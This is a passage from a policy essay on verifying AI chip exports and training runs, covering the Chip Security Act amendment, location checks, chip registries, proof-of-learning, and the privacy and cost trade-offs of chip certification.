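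The amendment would also let the department "verify" the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user. This is the closest any of these texts comes to an official registry of chips. The department could demand this information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips.

The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches, features that restrict where a chip works, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Its requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, so it would not provide a register of American developers' own clusters.

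The wording on how strict the checks must be appears to have weakened. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text from March, which called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the standard was consistency with the department's own recommendations. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that audits need only be "periodic". If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move out incriminating equipment or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Random or short-notice visits would make both harder.

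The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. According to Infobae, Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could comply, but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The objection is weaker now that Nvidia plans to require its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, for cloud companies outside the United States. But a tool that works for cooperative customers may not work against people who try to defeat it.

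A CSET cost comparison in September 2026 concluded that ping-based checks were more cost-effective than physical inspections, and that the best approach would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that proposed the landmark servers, explains in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a ping can reach every connected chip every day but gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors can look inside the warehouse, but they can't be there every day. Video tours are cheaper than visits but easier to stage, perhaps with AI-generated footage.

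Location checks also work better with ownership records. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining delay-based location checks with a central chip registry. A check may show that a chip is in Malaysia, but an official needs the registry to know whether it should be there.

On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the act to the defence bill. Two other bills would also be attached. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and includes provisions on remote access. People familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg that the three bills had changed little. Congress had not released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

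Even if the act becomes law in December, its first requirements may not apply until December 2027. Under the June wording, the department could take two years to assess better mechanisms and another two to require them, so the better mechanisms might not be in place until the end of 2030.

### From who runs a cluster to what it runs

A regulator can summon a named controller, demand documents and impose fines. This works well if the controller has staff and assets in the regulator's country. It works less well against a foreign company, although the threat of losing future chips gives the exporting country some leverage.

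The larger weakness in the fifth premise is that rules about AI development concern how chips are used, which a certificate does not show. If a certificate names Example Lab as the controller of 4,000 chips, the lab could be training a model, running an existing one or simulating the weather. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training computation, with no independent way to verify them.

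Cloud companies already have some of the missing evidence. For billing, they record which chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but one company's records don't cover a customer's work elsewhere. If every cloud company identified its customers by the same certified name, a regulator could add up each customer's use across companies. Egan and Heim, two researchers Ansari cites, propose that the cloud company count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

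To verify the training run itself, a regulator could use a method called proof-of-learning:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it uses between one save and the next.
2. It commits to these records by giving the regulator their hashes.
3. After training, the regulator picks some of the intervals at random.
4. For each interval, it starts from the saved weights, repeats the training with the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved weights.

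The regulator can check a run by repeating only a small part of it. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 3% of them, repeating 100 random intervals has about a 95% chance of including a false one and takes 1% of the original computation. The regulator must allow for small rounding differences between machines, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Because the developer may also refuse to hand over its weights and data, Shavit suggested that both sides run the check on a neutral cluster they both trust. Purely mathematical proofs that hide the data would take too much computation. He left a provably secure version to future research, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed the method as needing research.

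A chip with a protected environment inside it could also sign a statement that it had run a particular safety test, or that training had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. Ansari considers this method unready for large training runs, because they span hundreds or thousands of chips and protection across a whole cluster was not yet practical for routine use.

These methods verify the runs that a developer declares, but they don't reveal other runs. To calculate the largest run that the developer could have hidden on its chips, a regulator needs a reliable count of them, such as the certified one. At the speed assumed earlier, 4,000 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If verified runs account for 9 × 10^24, the developer still has to explain about 3 × 10^24. The chips may have been idle for that portion, but any hidden run on them could not have been larger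 than that.

### Domestic regulation, export control and treaties

The three main uses of certification depend on the premises to different degrees. The table combines Ansari's ratings of 20 hardware mechanisms with inferences about what certificates would add.

| Use | What certificates add | What else it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | One name for each customer across all cloud companies | Customer checks, usage records, tests of the models | Usage records exist, common customer checks are near-term |
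| Export control | A list of chips and lawful holders | Location checks, inspections, records of tenants and parent companies | Software location checks and registries are near-term |
| Agreement between rival states | A declared number of chips to check | Inspections, trusted hardware, metering of computation, proof of training | Inspections are possible now, most of the rest needs research |

A government that regulates its own companies has the least need for cryptography, because it can inspect company registers, compel witnesses and search buildings. Certificates would mainly save time and make it harder for a customer to split its work among several cloud companies. Ansari suggests that if operators cooperate, regulators could start with the performance counters in existing chips.

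Certification is best suited to export control. Authorities want to know where particular chips are and who has them, and certificates and location checks directly address both questions. Partial success still helps, because each diversion they detect or deter leaves a restricted buyer with less computing power. They don't have to show that the chips would have trained a dangerous model. The main gap is remote use, since detecting it requires customer records.

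Rival states would need nearly everything in the table to work. A hidden cluster might let one side break the agreement, and neither side would trust the other's customer records or chip maker. The 2025 verification studies by Baker, Harack and their colleagues therefore proposed joint inspections and simple monitoring devices that both sides could examine. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that no single technique protects chip production well enough against tampering, and recommends several layers of checks by neutral third parties. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least developed. He would accept hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break into.

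### Privacy, power and small holders

A record of every exported chip's location and user would be valuable to competitors, who could see how fast a company was expanding, and to spies or saboteurs choosing a target. Replacing names with customer numbers would reduce the damage from a leak. But officials investigating front companies need the names, and collecting more ownership information means a leak would reveal more. Countries with laws that keep data within their borders may also object. Huizenga's amendment requires the department to propose rules flexible enough to accommodate those countries.

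Certification gives an authority power over buyers even if it cannot switch off their chips. Under the amendment, the Commerce Department could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so it could favor some buyers over others. Cloud companies and lenders might all refuse to deal with a buyer that was removed from the record. A right of appeal and a public list of reasons for refusal would limit this power, but the department would be slower to act against smugglers if it had to give reasons and hear appeals first. The neutral verifiers proposed for chip production might also be acceptable to foreign buyers of certified chips.

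Fixed costs would fall most heavily on small holders. If identity checks, record-keeping and an annual audit cost each holder $20,000, a company with 100,000 chips would pay 20 cents per chip, while a university with 20 chips would pay $1,000 per chip. Exempting small holders seems reasonable because most pose little risk, but if the exemption covered anyone with up to 100 chips, a smuggler could spread 4,096 chips among 41 front companies. The regulator could count chips by ultimate parent, as the remote-access rule does for tenants, though it would then have to check who controlled the small holders too.
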